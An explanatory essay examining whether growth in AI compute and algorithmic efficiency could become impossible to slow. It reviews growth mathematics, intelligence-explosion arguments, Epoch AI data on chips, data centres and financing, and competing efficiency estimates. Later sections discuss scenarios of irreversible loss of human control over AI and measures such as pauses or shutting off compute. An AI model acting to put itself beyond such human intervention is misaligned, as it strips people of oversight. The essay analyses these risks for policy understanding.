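# Whether the growth of AI compute and algorithmic efficiency can pass a threshold after which it cannot be slowed

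## Fast growth, self-sustaining growth and growth that cannot be slowed

Developers improve artificial intelligence (AI) systems mainly by training them with more computing power, or compute, and by finding better algorithms, which get more out of each unit of compute. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work. Chan, Winter and colleagues report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Each improvement therefore helps produce the next, and this feedback might speed up growth.

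People who worry about the growth of AI compute and algorithmic efficiency sometimes speak of a point of no return, after which nobody could slow the growth down. The phrase combines the claims that growth is fast, that it sustains itself and that it cannot be slowed. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the others.

### The quantities that grow

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second supply about 8 × 10^25 FLOP in ninety days. Experimental compute is the compute developers use for research runs other than the final training of a released model, such as training two hundred small models to choose the settings for a large one.

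Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a result that took 10^24 FLOP last year takes half of that now, efficiency has doubled. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate this with GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The training time needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of roughly 2.5 a year.

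Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a developer with four times the compute and three times the efficiency has twelve times the effective compute. This is a simplification because it assumes that an algorithmic gain helps a small model as much as a large one, which Cunningham and colleagues themselves think is often false.

Elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If one per cent more researchers produce half a per cent more algorithmic improvements, the elasticity is 0.5. If it stays at 0.5, doubling the number of researchers produces about 41 per cent more improvements instead of 100.

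### Doubling times that stay constant and doubling times that shrink

Growth is exponential when its doubling time stays constant, whether that time is three months or thirty years, and faster than exponential when its doubling time keeps shrinking towards zero. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord shows that this second description covers two quite different things, which the usual models do not distinguish.

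If a quantity first doubles in twelve months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before it (6 months, 3, 1.5 and so on), the total time never exceeds twenty-four months. This is hyperbolic growth, and the formula reaches infinity at month 24, which is called a finite-time singularity. If each doubling instead takes twelve months divided by its number in the sequence (12 months, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on), the doubling times also shrink towards zero, but their sum has no upper limit. The quantity then eventually exceeds every exponential but is still finite on every date.

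| Doublings completed | Size (start = 1) | Months, constant doubling time | Months, doubling times 12, 6, 4, 3 … | Months, doubling times 12, 6, 3, 1.5 … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | 32 | 60 | 27.4 | 23.25 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 35.1 | 23.98 |
| 100 | about 10^30 | 1,200 | 62.2 | just under 24 |

Economists usually write such growth as Ȧ = kA^r, where A is the quantity, Ȧ is its increase per unit of time and k is a constant. Growth is exponential when r = 1, and when r is above 1, each doubling time is the previous one divided by 2^(r−1). At r = 2 this gives the halving series. At r = 1.1 each doubling time is only about 7 per cent shorter than the last, but the singularity still arrives after about fifteen years. In this family of formulas, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. That result depends on the choice of formula, since Ord's counterexample,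 Ȧ = A log A, produces double-exponential growth, close to the fourth column of the table, and never reaches infinity.

Even when a growth formula has a singularity, the real quantity it describes will not become infinite, and Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field believes it will. Researchers expect the formula to stop fitting before then, much as an exponential curve stops fitting when a population runs out of room. One thing that would make it stop fitting for AI is the generation time, which is how long an improvement takes to help produce the next one. Ord shows that growth can reach a singularity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If the generation time is fixed, ever larger improvements in each round can still make growth faster than exponential, but the quantity stays finite at every date.

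### Good's explosion and its later definitions

The British statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea of runaway improvement in machines in an IBM lecture (Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*). He imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, good enough to design a better one, and wrote that an "explosion" would then "clearly occur". He also guessed that no mechanical brain would be of much use until it came near a "critical size", so the world would go very quickly from having no good machines to having many.

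The most widely quoted version came six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but the missed date doesn't refute the argument, which only describes what would follow if one were built.

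The argument does not justify the word "unquestionably", because it does not establish how much better each new machine would be or how long it would take to design. Suppose the first redesign doubles performance, the next adds 50 per cent, the one after that 25 per cent, and so on, with the percentage gain halving each time. Every machine would improve on its predecessor, but performance would never reach five times its starting value. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection in economic terms, arguing that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some input that AI cannot supply limits the loop.

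They separate four terms that writers often use interchangeably:

| Term | Definition in Cunningham and colleagues, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| Feedback loop | A system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow. Most technologies arguably have such loops, and AI has had them for a long time. |
| R&D automatability | AI can, on its own, make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. People may still do the work, because of slow adoption or regulation. |
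| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities while outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, do not grow at all. |
| Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. |

The list omits "recursive self-improvement" because the phrase has several meanings. A note published alongside the paper by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, explains that some people use it for any feedback at all, others only for feedback strong enough to give faster-than-exponential growth, and others for AI that improves itself with no human help. "Intelligence explosion" is also ambiguous. Chan and colleagues, a large group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, use it to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. This definition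 does not require growth to reach infinity, so a proof that it cannot would not answer their concern. The two papers agree that the feedback is getting stronger but is probably not yet strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. Exactly how strong it must be is a formal question about elasticities.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI systems improve the algorithms and data used to train their successors. In the chip technology loop, they do the research and design work of firms such as Nvidia and TSMC. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build the factories and make more chips. Training a new frontier model takes about three months, producing a useful stock of chips with new technology takes many months, and building a new factory takes years. Forethought expects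 AI to automate the software work first and the factories last. If a loop is too weak, automating it produces only a temporary burst of faster progress.

### What a point of no return would require

Someone who says that AI growth has passed the point of no return may mean that it is fast, that it sustains itself, that it is heading for a singularity, or that no available action could slow it in the time that matters. Public discussion does little to distinguish these claims. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes the declaration "We are in the Singularity" and then reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers "the AI exponential". Mathematically, the two descriptions contradict each other, since an exponential has no singularity. Whether people could intervene is a separate question from both.

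Fast growth can be easy to stop. If a company doubles its stock of chips every year because investors pay for them, the doubling ends when the investors stop paying.

Self-sustaining growth can still be slowed or stopped. It can continue without an increase in outside inputs, but it still needs the inputs it already has. A data centre that uses no more electricity than it did last year stops at once if somebody cuts its supply. A sourdough culture multiplies with only flour and water, but nearly stops in a refrigerator. Engineers shut down nuclear reactors, and health authorities have ended epidemics, while those processes could still sustain themselves. Self-sustaining growth can also run out without intervention. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. If these run at 50 per cent of the chip's potential,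 AI can at most double their efficiency, so any acceleration from this source would be temporary.

According to the same paper, political and social barriers "could stop it in its tracks". As support, it cites the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition. That is decent evidence that people can obstruct the growth of compute, but it bears less on a software loop running on chips that a company already owns, since better algorithms don't need local approval. Forethought's estimates of how likely each loop is to accelerate explicitly exclude human bottlenecks such as regulation and conflict, so they don't show what would happen if people tried to intervene.

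The human population once grew along a curve that led to a singularity, but later departed from it. The economist Michael Kremer, whose work Ord summarises, found in 1993 that over the last million years the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. That is the r = 2 case, in which each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. The growth rate has fallen since the late 1960s, mostly because families had fewer children. A hyperbola that fits past growth can help predict the near future if the causes persist, but it doesn't show which of those causes people can change.

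Growth cannot be slowed when nobody who might act has an available measure that would lower the growth rate before the harm they want to avoid occurs. This depends on who is acting (one company, one government or all governments together), what they control and how quickly they can use it. Even modest exponential growth could be impossible to slow if hundreds of small developers drove it in countries with no common authority.

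Speed matters because faster growth leaves less time to act. Suppose that a law takes eighteen months to pass. With a constant doubling time of twelve months, the quantity grows about 2.8-fold before the law passes. If the first doubling takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the quantity grows fourfold in that time. All the remaining doublings in the formula then fall within the next six months, so a second law would come too late. An order to switch off a data centre takes effect within hours and would work in either case, if someone has the authority to give it and is willing to. This is why Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as the evidence comes in. Ord mentions candidates such as monthly limits on capability gains and enforced pauses at set levels of capability, but listing these measures does not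 show that they would still work once the acceleration was under way.

Good thought the run-up could be influenced. In the 1959 lecture he favoured simulating intelligence on ordinary computers because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. In 1965 he called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

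### Irreversible levels and irreversible rates

Mistaking irreversible gains for unstoppable growth also makes the point of no return look closer than it may be. Gains in algorithmic efficiency are, for practical purposes, irreversible because thousands of people know the methods. If all research on algorithms ended tomorrow, the 700-fold saving on GPT-2-level training would remain, but efficiency would stop improving.

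In the notation above, A is a stock and Ȧ is the flow that adds to it, so people can stop the flow without reducing the stock. Effective compute is less permanent than efficiency, because owners can switch chips off and chips wear out. With efficiency at 8 and compute at 100, effective compute is 800. If a government takes three quarters of the chips out of use, effective compute falls to 200 while efficiency stays at 8. The remaining knowledge also makes a pause fragile, because anyone who gets the chips back starts again with efficiency at 8 rather than 1.

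Growth would be impossible to slow only if algorithms kept improving after people had withdrawn the compute, electricity and staff, or if people had lost the power to withdraw them. Some of the gravest recent warnings are about that kind of loss of control. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to take off relatively gradually, on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano is calling the loss of control irreversible, not the growth, and control could in principle be lost while capabilities were growing slowly or hardly at all.

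## How fast AI compute has grown and what pays for it

Compute is easier to measure than algorithmic progress because it runs on chips that somebody has to make, house and power. But "AI compute" can mean the operations that went into one model, all the AI chips in the world or the capacity of a single site, and these have grown at different rates. Most public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on AI models, chips and data centres.

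### Training runs

In 2022 Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models had grown by a factor of about 4 a year since 2010. After adding many newer models, it found that the trend had held and recommended a factor of 4 to 5 a year as a summary. The September 2025 version of Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010. For frontier language models alone, Epoch AI estimates a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of 4 to 6. The largest training run in its records, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

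Researchers can estimate a training run's compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed achieved and the run's duration. In an example from Epoch AI, a hundred H100s (an Nvidia chip with a peak of about 10^15 operations a second) running at 30 per cent of their peak for two months perform roughly 10^23 operations. The method fails when a company reveals neither its chips nor the duration. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. Published estimates therefore can't show whether training compute kept growing four- or fivefold in 2026, the year that matters most for claims about recent acceleration. The best indirect evidence is OpenAI's total compute, which grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025.

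Some of the growth in training compute came from longer training runs, which cannot keep getting longer indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth rate of 4.8 times a year to longer runs. It also reports that runs lengthened by 1.4 times a year, which would account for closer to a fifth of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Without longer runs, compute would have grown between 2.8 and 3.4 times a year. Epoch's analysts think runs much longer than a year are unlikely under current conditions, so developers who want to keep up the old rate will need bigger clusters or several clusters at once. Google already used several clusters for Gemini 2.5 Pro, as did OpenAI for GPT-4.5.

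### The world's stock of chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts sales of different chips into H100 equivalents by dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations by that of an H100. One of Google's TPU v7 chips counts as 2.3 H100s. The sales figures come from company revenue, financial disclosures and analysts' reports. Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to quarterly sales since 2022 and found that they grew by a factor of 3.3 a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.7 to 4.1.

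That average combines a surge with a slower period. According to Epoch AI, the capacity that chipmakers added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, but has grown by a factor of only about 2.5 a year since 2024. Signs of further slowing are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Cumulative capacity roughly tripled during 2025 and grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. So, if anything, the world's chip capacity has recently been taking longer to double, whereas faster-than-exponential growth would require the doubling time to shrink.

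The choice of unit affects this conclusion. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian account of Epoch's latest estimate, reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak operations grew 2.6-fold. Newer Nvidia chips do much better on the agent measure, which also counts memory and the links between chips. But this capacity is theoretical, and when Epoch's analysts checked it on one real model, Kimi K3, a leading Nvidia system achieved about half the predicted throughput.

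Sales figures also include chips that have not yet been installed. Buyers had acquired about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. For most types of chip, the high estimate is about twice the low one, and the estimates for Amazon's chips are the least certain.

### The largest sites

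*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months. The number of chips in them and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. Power use doubled annually, and hardware cost grew 1.9-fold. The dataset covers 10 to 20 per cent of existing capacity, so a large system missing from it could change these figures.

More recently, satellite images and building permits have improved coverage. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis held the record in September 2024, with the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips, and Meta's Prometheus held it in May 2026, with the equivalent of 760,000. In Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for electrical capacity doubles only every ten months, because newer chips do more computing per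 watt. These records come from a handful of buildings, and satellite images don't show whether the chips inside are training models or serving customers.

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, notable models | since 2010 | 4.4× | 5.6 months |
| Training compute, frontier language models | since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Capacity of chips sold per quarter | since 2022 | 3.3× | 7 months |
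| Capacity of chips sold per quarter | since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Computing record for one site | since August 2024 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Power record for one site | since mid-2024 | 2.3× | 10 months |

### Why final training runs are a minority of research compute

Training compute can grow faster than the stock of chips for a while because the final training run of a released model uses only a small part of a developer's compute. Developers can't tell in advance which design, data mixture or training method will work best at scale, so they try many, mostly in smaller runs, and abandon most before training the final model. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies often use a large part of their compute for experiments, though the exact division of research spending is among the biggest unknowns they list.

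A training run the size of Grok 4's would have used roughly 5 per cent of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Such a run takes about 19 million chip-days on H100s at 30 per cent of peak speed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 400,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, which comes to about 380 million chip-days over the year if the number rose steadily. Even if serving customers took 70 per cent of that compute, the run would have used only about a sixth of the rest. OpenAI trains more than one model and may have done larger runs than outsiders know of, so training could have taken a larger share.

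Epoch AI thinks that even if developers' total compute grew more slowly, they could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two by giving final training runs a larger share of the total. That would leave less for experiments, and the share can't exceed 100 per cent.

### How capability pays for chips

Compute growth has its own financial feedback loop. A more capable model brings in revenue and investment, which the developer spends on chips that make the next model more capable. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to their model of AI progress by having economic output finance compute.

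Improvements in AI capability have lately brought large increases in revenue. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, as demand for coding and agent tasks surged, and reportedly approached $45 billion by May. Anthropic's spending on compute reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the previous year's figure.

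Both companies rent most of their chips, so cloud firms receive much of this money and buy more chips. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) puts the capital spending of Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft at $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118 per cent more than a year earlier. Over the first nine months of the year, their capital spending was 2.3 per cent of American GDP, up from 1.33 per cent in 2025. Analysts expect it to be well over $1 trillion in 2027.

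Chips have become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. If spending grows by 70 per cent, as it did in 2025, it buys about 2.2 times as much computing capacity as the year before (1.7 × 1.3). At the latest rate of spending growth, it would buy 2.8 times as much if prices kept falling. But tight supply raised the price of an hour on a rented chip by about 30 per cent in 2026, so some of the extra spending probably went on higher prices rather than more capacity.

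The last step, from chips to capability, is also expensive. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. On a logarithmic scale, this increase in spending accounts for about 60 per cent of the growth in training compute. The rest came from getting more compute for each dollar, mainly through better hardware.

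Current revenue covers some of this spending, but most of it seems to depend on future demand. Anthropic's customers seem to have covered its compute bill for the second quarter, though not necessarily its other costs, since the bill came to $24 billion a year, less than its annualised revenue. But the firms that build the data centres are spending $230 billion a quarter, or $920 billion a year, which is about twenty times Anthropic's annualised revenue in May. This comparison exaggerates the gap between spending and revenue, because other AI products also earn money, the firms use chips for their own advertising and recommendations, and chips last for several years. Still, these factors don't seem to explain most of the gap.

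Until recently the firms could pay for this bet with profits from their existing businesses. Now Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle each spend more on capital projects than their operations bring in, according to Understanding AI, so they need savings or outside capital. Lenders and shareholders could therefore slow the growth of compute by becoming less optimistic. The loop would then work in reverse, with disappointing revenue leading to fewer chips and slower gains in capability. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues point out in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the railway, electrification and dot-com booms all brought downturns before people saw the full benefits. Understanding AI nevertheless thinks the case for a bubble is weaker than it was a year ago, because AI revenue has grown faster than investment. Epoch AI, in an August 2026 study of Anthropic, also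 judged financing unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

### Power, memory and construction

Even with enough money, AI companies can't buy more chips and electricity than suppliers can currently deliver. Epoch AI calls power a key constraint. A one-gigawatt site draws as much power as about a million American homes. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* cites a Stanford estimate that AI data centres used about 29.6 gigawatts worldwide in late 2025, of which the chips used 11.8. If the total doubled every year, as the power use of leading systems has, it would reach about 240 gigawatts in three years, more than enough to power every home in the United States.

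Memory is another limit. In a step called advanced packaging, manufacturers join an AI chip's processor, called a logic die, to stacks of high-bandwidth memory that feed it data. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists a March 2026 finding that packaging and memory, not logic dies, limited AI chip output in 2025.

Construction also takes time, although builders have been fast. Epoch AI (2025) found that gigawatt-scale data centres can take two years or less, and xAI completed the first stage of Colossus in 122 days. Larger investments run into slower processes, for which Epoch AI gives these estimates:

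| What limits the expansion | Size of the developer's investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

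It uses these figures to derive a rule that each tenfold increase in compute lengthens lead times by about a year. Investors want to see the returns on one expansion before they pay for the next, so longer lead times slow the whole sequence.

If the chip stock grows 3.3-fold a year, a tenfold rise takes 1.93 years. If each tenfold rise takes a year longer, it takes 2.93 years, and growth falls to 10^(1/2.93), or about 2.2-fold a year. The doubling time lengthens from 7 months to between 10 and 11. With a delay of eight months per tenfold rise, growth would be 2.4-fold a year, and with four months it would be 2.8-fold. Epoch's article also mentions these two shorter delays, and the evidence does not settle which of the three is right. If the delay stays at a full year, growth can never exceed tenfold a year, however much money is available, because each tenfold rise takes at least a year.

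The article forecast a longer delay than this calculation gives. It extrapolated OpenAI's spending to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, then moved the date to about 2035. One extra year per tenfold rise would delay the cluster by less than two years, so the forecast apparently assumes that delays accumulate from one round of investment to the next. So far the leading developers have not slowed down as forecast. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in 2025, from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. Growth in worldwide chip sales has slowed to 2.5 times a year, but that could be due to the end of the 2023 surge rather than longer lead times. Automated construction might also shorten the delays, though the article treats this as speculative.

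### A slowdown that did not come

An earlier forecast identified real constraints on compute growth but was badly wrong about when they would slow it. In 2022 CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued that compute could not keep growing at the rate of the previous decade and that a slowdown "may have already begun". One of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as a well-known model of 2012, a growth rate of about 5.3 times a year. CSET gave three reasons to expect a slowdown: training was expensive, chips were scarce, and very large models caused congestion in the data traffic between processors.

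Training compute kept growing about fivefold a year, at least until 2025, when the data become sparse. Costs rose as CSET expected, but investors paid them. Chipmakers increased supply sharply in 2023, and by 2024 engineers were building clusters of more than 100,000 chips, whereas clusters of 10,000 had been rare in 2019. CSET was right about the constraints but underestimated how much money and engineering effort people would put into overcoming them.

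Cost is a more serious constraint now, because AI takes up much more of the economy. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so they can still grow faster than the total by taking a larger share. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20 per cent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's tripled, they would use about 80 per cent within five years. After that, fourfold growth would require capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion, or nearly 1 per cent of world output. Four doublings would bring it to about 16 per cent of today's output, which Epoch's analyst considers feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth. Without such a boom, the stock of compute would still grow, but more slowly, because even flat spending would add chips for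 years.

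## How algorithmic efficiency is measured

Researchers infer algorithmic efficiency because they can't count it directly, as they can chips. They compare how much better models have become with how much compute went into them, and credit algorithms with any improvement the compute doesn't explain. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists estimate technological progress, as the economic growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, known as the Solow residual.

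Suppose one developer trained a model in 2022 with 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and another used 10^23 FLOP in 2025 to train a model with the same score. The compute needed for that score fell 27-fold in three years, or threefold a year. More often, the newer model uses more compute and also scores higher. Researchers then need a scaling law, a formula for how performance rises with compute when the methods stay the same, to estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach the higher score. If the newer model used 10 times the older model's compute, and the old methods would have needed 270 times the older model's compute, better algorithms account for the remaining factor of 27.

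Any error in the inputs ends up in the residual. If the 2025 developer actually used 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the yearly factor drops from 3 to 2.4. Over short intervals, such errors can produce absurd estimates. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold improvement every month would compound to 5^12, or about 240 million times, in a year. Anson Ho, who gives this example in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), doubts that the comparison reflects any real progress.

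### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

Most later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023 and recorded how well each predicted the next word in standard collections of text. They then fitted a scaling law of the form

L = p/N^α + q/D^β

where L is the model's prediction error, N is its number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets), D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. To represent better algorithms, they let each parameter and each word of text count for more in later years, by factors that grow exponentially with the publication date. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rates of the two factors add up to the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency.

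One study found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore rose by a factor of 2.7 a year (interval 1.8 to 6.3), which later papers usually round to 3. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the trend gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold, though no pair of models in the data shows a gain that large. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so on a logarithmic scale it contributed somewhat less than two thirds of the growth in effective compute.

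The same data provide a weak test of whether algorithmic progress was speeding up. Ho and colleagues compared the rates before and after various cut-off years. Progress was much faster after the start of 2017 than before it, but the other cut-offs made little difference. The researchers don't regard this as strong evidence of a speed-up, though the data are too noisy to rule out a moderate one.

A more serious problem is that the formula uses the same algorithm quality for every developer at a given date. Some developers have better methods than others, and if those developers also have more compute, the formula can't easily separate the two advantages. Parker Whitfill, now at METR, has argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the published one. Anson Ho, first author on the 2024 paper, calls Whitfill's argument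 "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

Whitfill's own estimate, from a 2025 paper with Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, is still close to the original figure. Cunningham and colleagues report the estimate as 3.5 times a year for the whole training process. Epoch AI lists it as 3, with an interval of 2 to 40, and notes that it mostly reflects pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training, the later stage that turns that model into a useful assistant or reasoner, is harder to study because companies publish little about how much compute they use for it.

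To track progress over many years, researchers also need a measure of capability that lasts. A benchmark that was hard in 2022 may be trivial by 2025. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by combining 38 benchmarks into one scale, the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that capability follows

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

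where k is the benefit from more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, since models within a generation share the same methods and data. The average was 0.168. With that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, and dividing one by the other gives an efficiency gain of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times a year.

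This figure depends heavily on k. A smaller k means that compute explains less of the progress, leaving more for algorithms, and that a developer would need more compute to match any given algorithmic gain. The LLaMA 2 models imply a factor of 4 a year and the LLaMA 3.1 models a factor of 20. With statistical error included, the range is from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. Twelve models from one company are limited evidence for such an important number. The researchers are also suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

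In February 2026 Anson Ho reviewed the published estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, which range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. His best guess for all of training, including post-training, was 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. This is a judgement rather than a calculation, and he says it might change from day to day. As a check, he compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025. The newer model used about the same training compute and did much better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies that efficiency grew 2 to 5 times a year.

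The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a study of models from 2023 to 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI. For each level of capability, it selects the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them and fits a line through them. In the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. An average with subjective weights gives about 60-fold, the figure in the title. In comments on the LessWrong version, the author prefers the median because outliers affect it less. The author also concedes that the data leave out proprietary models whose compute is not public, but expects this to make the estimate too low.

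| Estimate | What it covers | Factor per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7, usually rounded to 3 | 1.8–6.3 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Mostly pre-training | 3–3.5 | 2–40 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Most capable models, without distilled ones | 6 | 1–50 |
| Epoch AI (2026) | All training, by judgement | 10 | 2–50 |
| MIRI (2025) | Catching up with a level already reached, 2023–2025 | 16 (median) or 60 (weighted) | 2–200, around a forecast of 20 |

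### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates in the table cover different stages of training and don't all measure the same kind of saving, so the rise in the factors from top to bottom is not evidence that progress has accelerated.

The 2024 estimate leaves out post-training. This omission matters more for recent models, because developers use post-training to teach them to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on mathematics and science benchmarks. If a study includes this gain but its data end in 2025, its estimated yearly rate will be high even if no other gain of the same size follows.

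MIRI's study measures catching up, which is easier than reaching a score first. Once somebody has built a model with a certain score, others can copy the published methods, avoid the failed experiments and train on the leader's output. In distillation, for example, developers train a small model to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97 per cent of the performance of the language model BERT with 3 per cent of the training compute. This appears to be a 33-fold gain in efficiency only because the calculation leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Distillation also doesn't help a developer get beyond the best existing model. A catch-up rate of 16 or 60 is therefore much better evidence of how soon small developers can match today's leaders than of how fast the leaders are improving. The *Rosetta Stone* paper excludes distilled models for this reason.

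Better training data also make algorithmic progress harder to measure. Ho and colleagues couldn't tell whether later models needed less text because their algorithms learned more from it or because the text was better. Developers now filter their training text heavily, generate some of it with other models and pay specialist firms for more. One of these firms, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025. Epoch AI thinks that most of the measured progress may come from data, partly because the algorithms haven't changed enough to explain it. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, it would have risen almost a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two designs are fairly similar. But some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find fast progress, so better data may not be the whole explanation.

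Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post, lists three figures that imply halving times of six to eight months: the 2024 estimate, Dario Amodei's guess of about a fourfold improvement a year, and a threefold yearly improvement that researchers derived from falling prices. Prices reflect the cost of running a finished model, whereas the 2024 estimate concerns the compute needed to train one. The two could easily change at different rates.

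### Gains that appear only at scale

All these methods assume that an algorithmic improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by trying to account for the 22,000-fold gain using the inventions that supposedly produced it.

Researchers took a small Transformer, the type of network introduced in 2017 and used in nearly all current language models. They removed its refinements one by one and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most refinements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Together, the refinements and the Transformer design reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the older type of network that had led the field. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a factor of 21.7, so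 the improvements partly overlap, and combining gains from separate papers this way will probably overestimate the total.

For improvements they couldn't test well, they took figures from other studies: a factor of about 2 for networks that use only some of their parameters on each word, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into units. That brings the total gain to a factor of 76, about 290 times smaller than the published gain.

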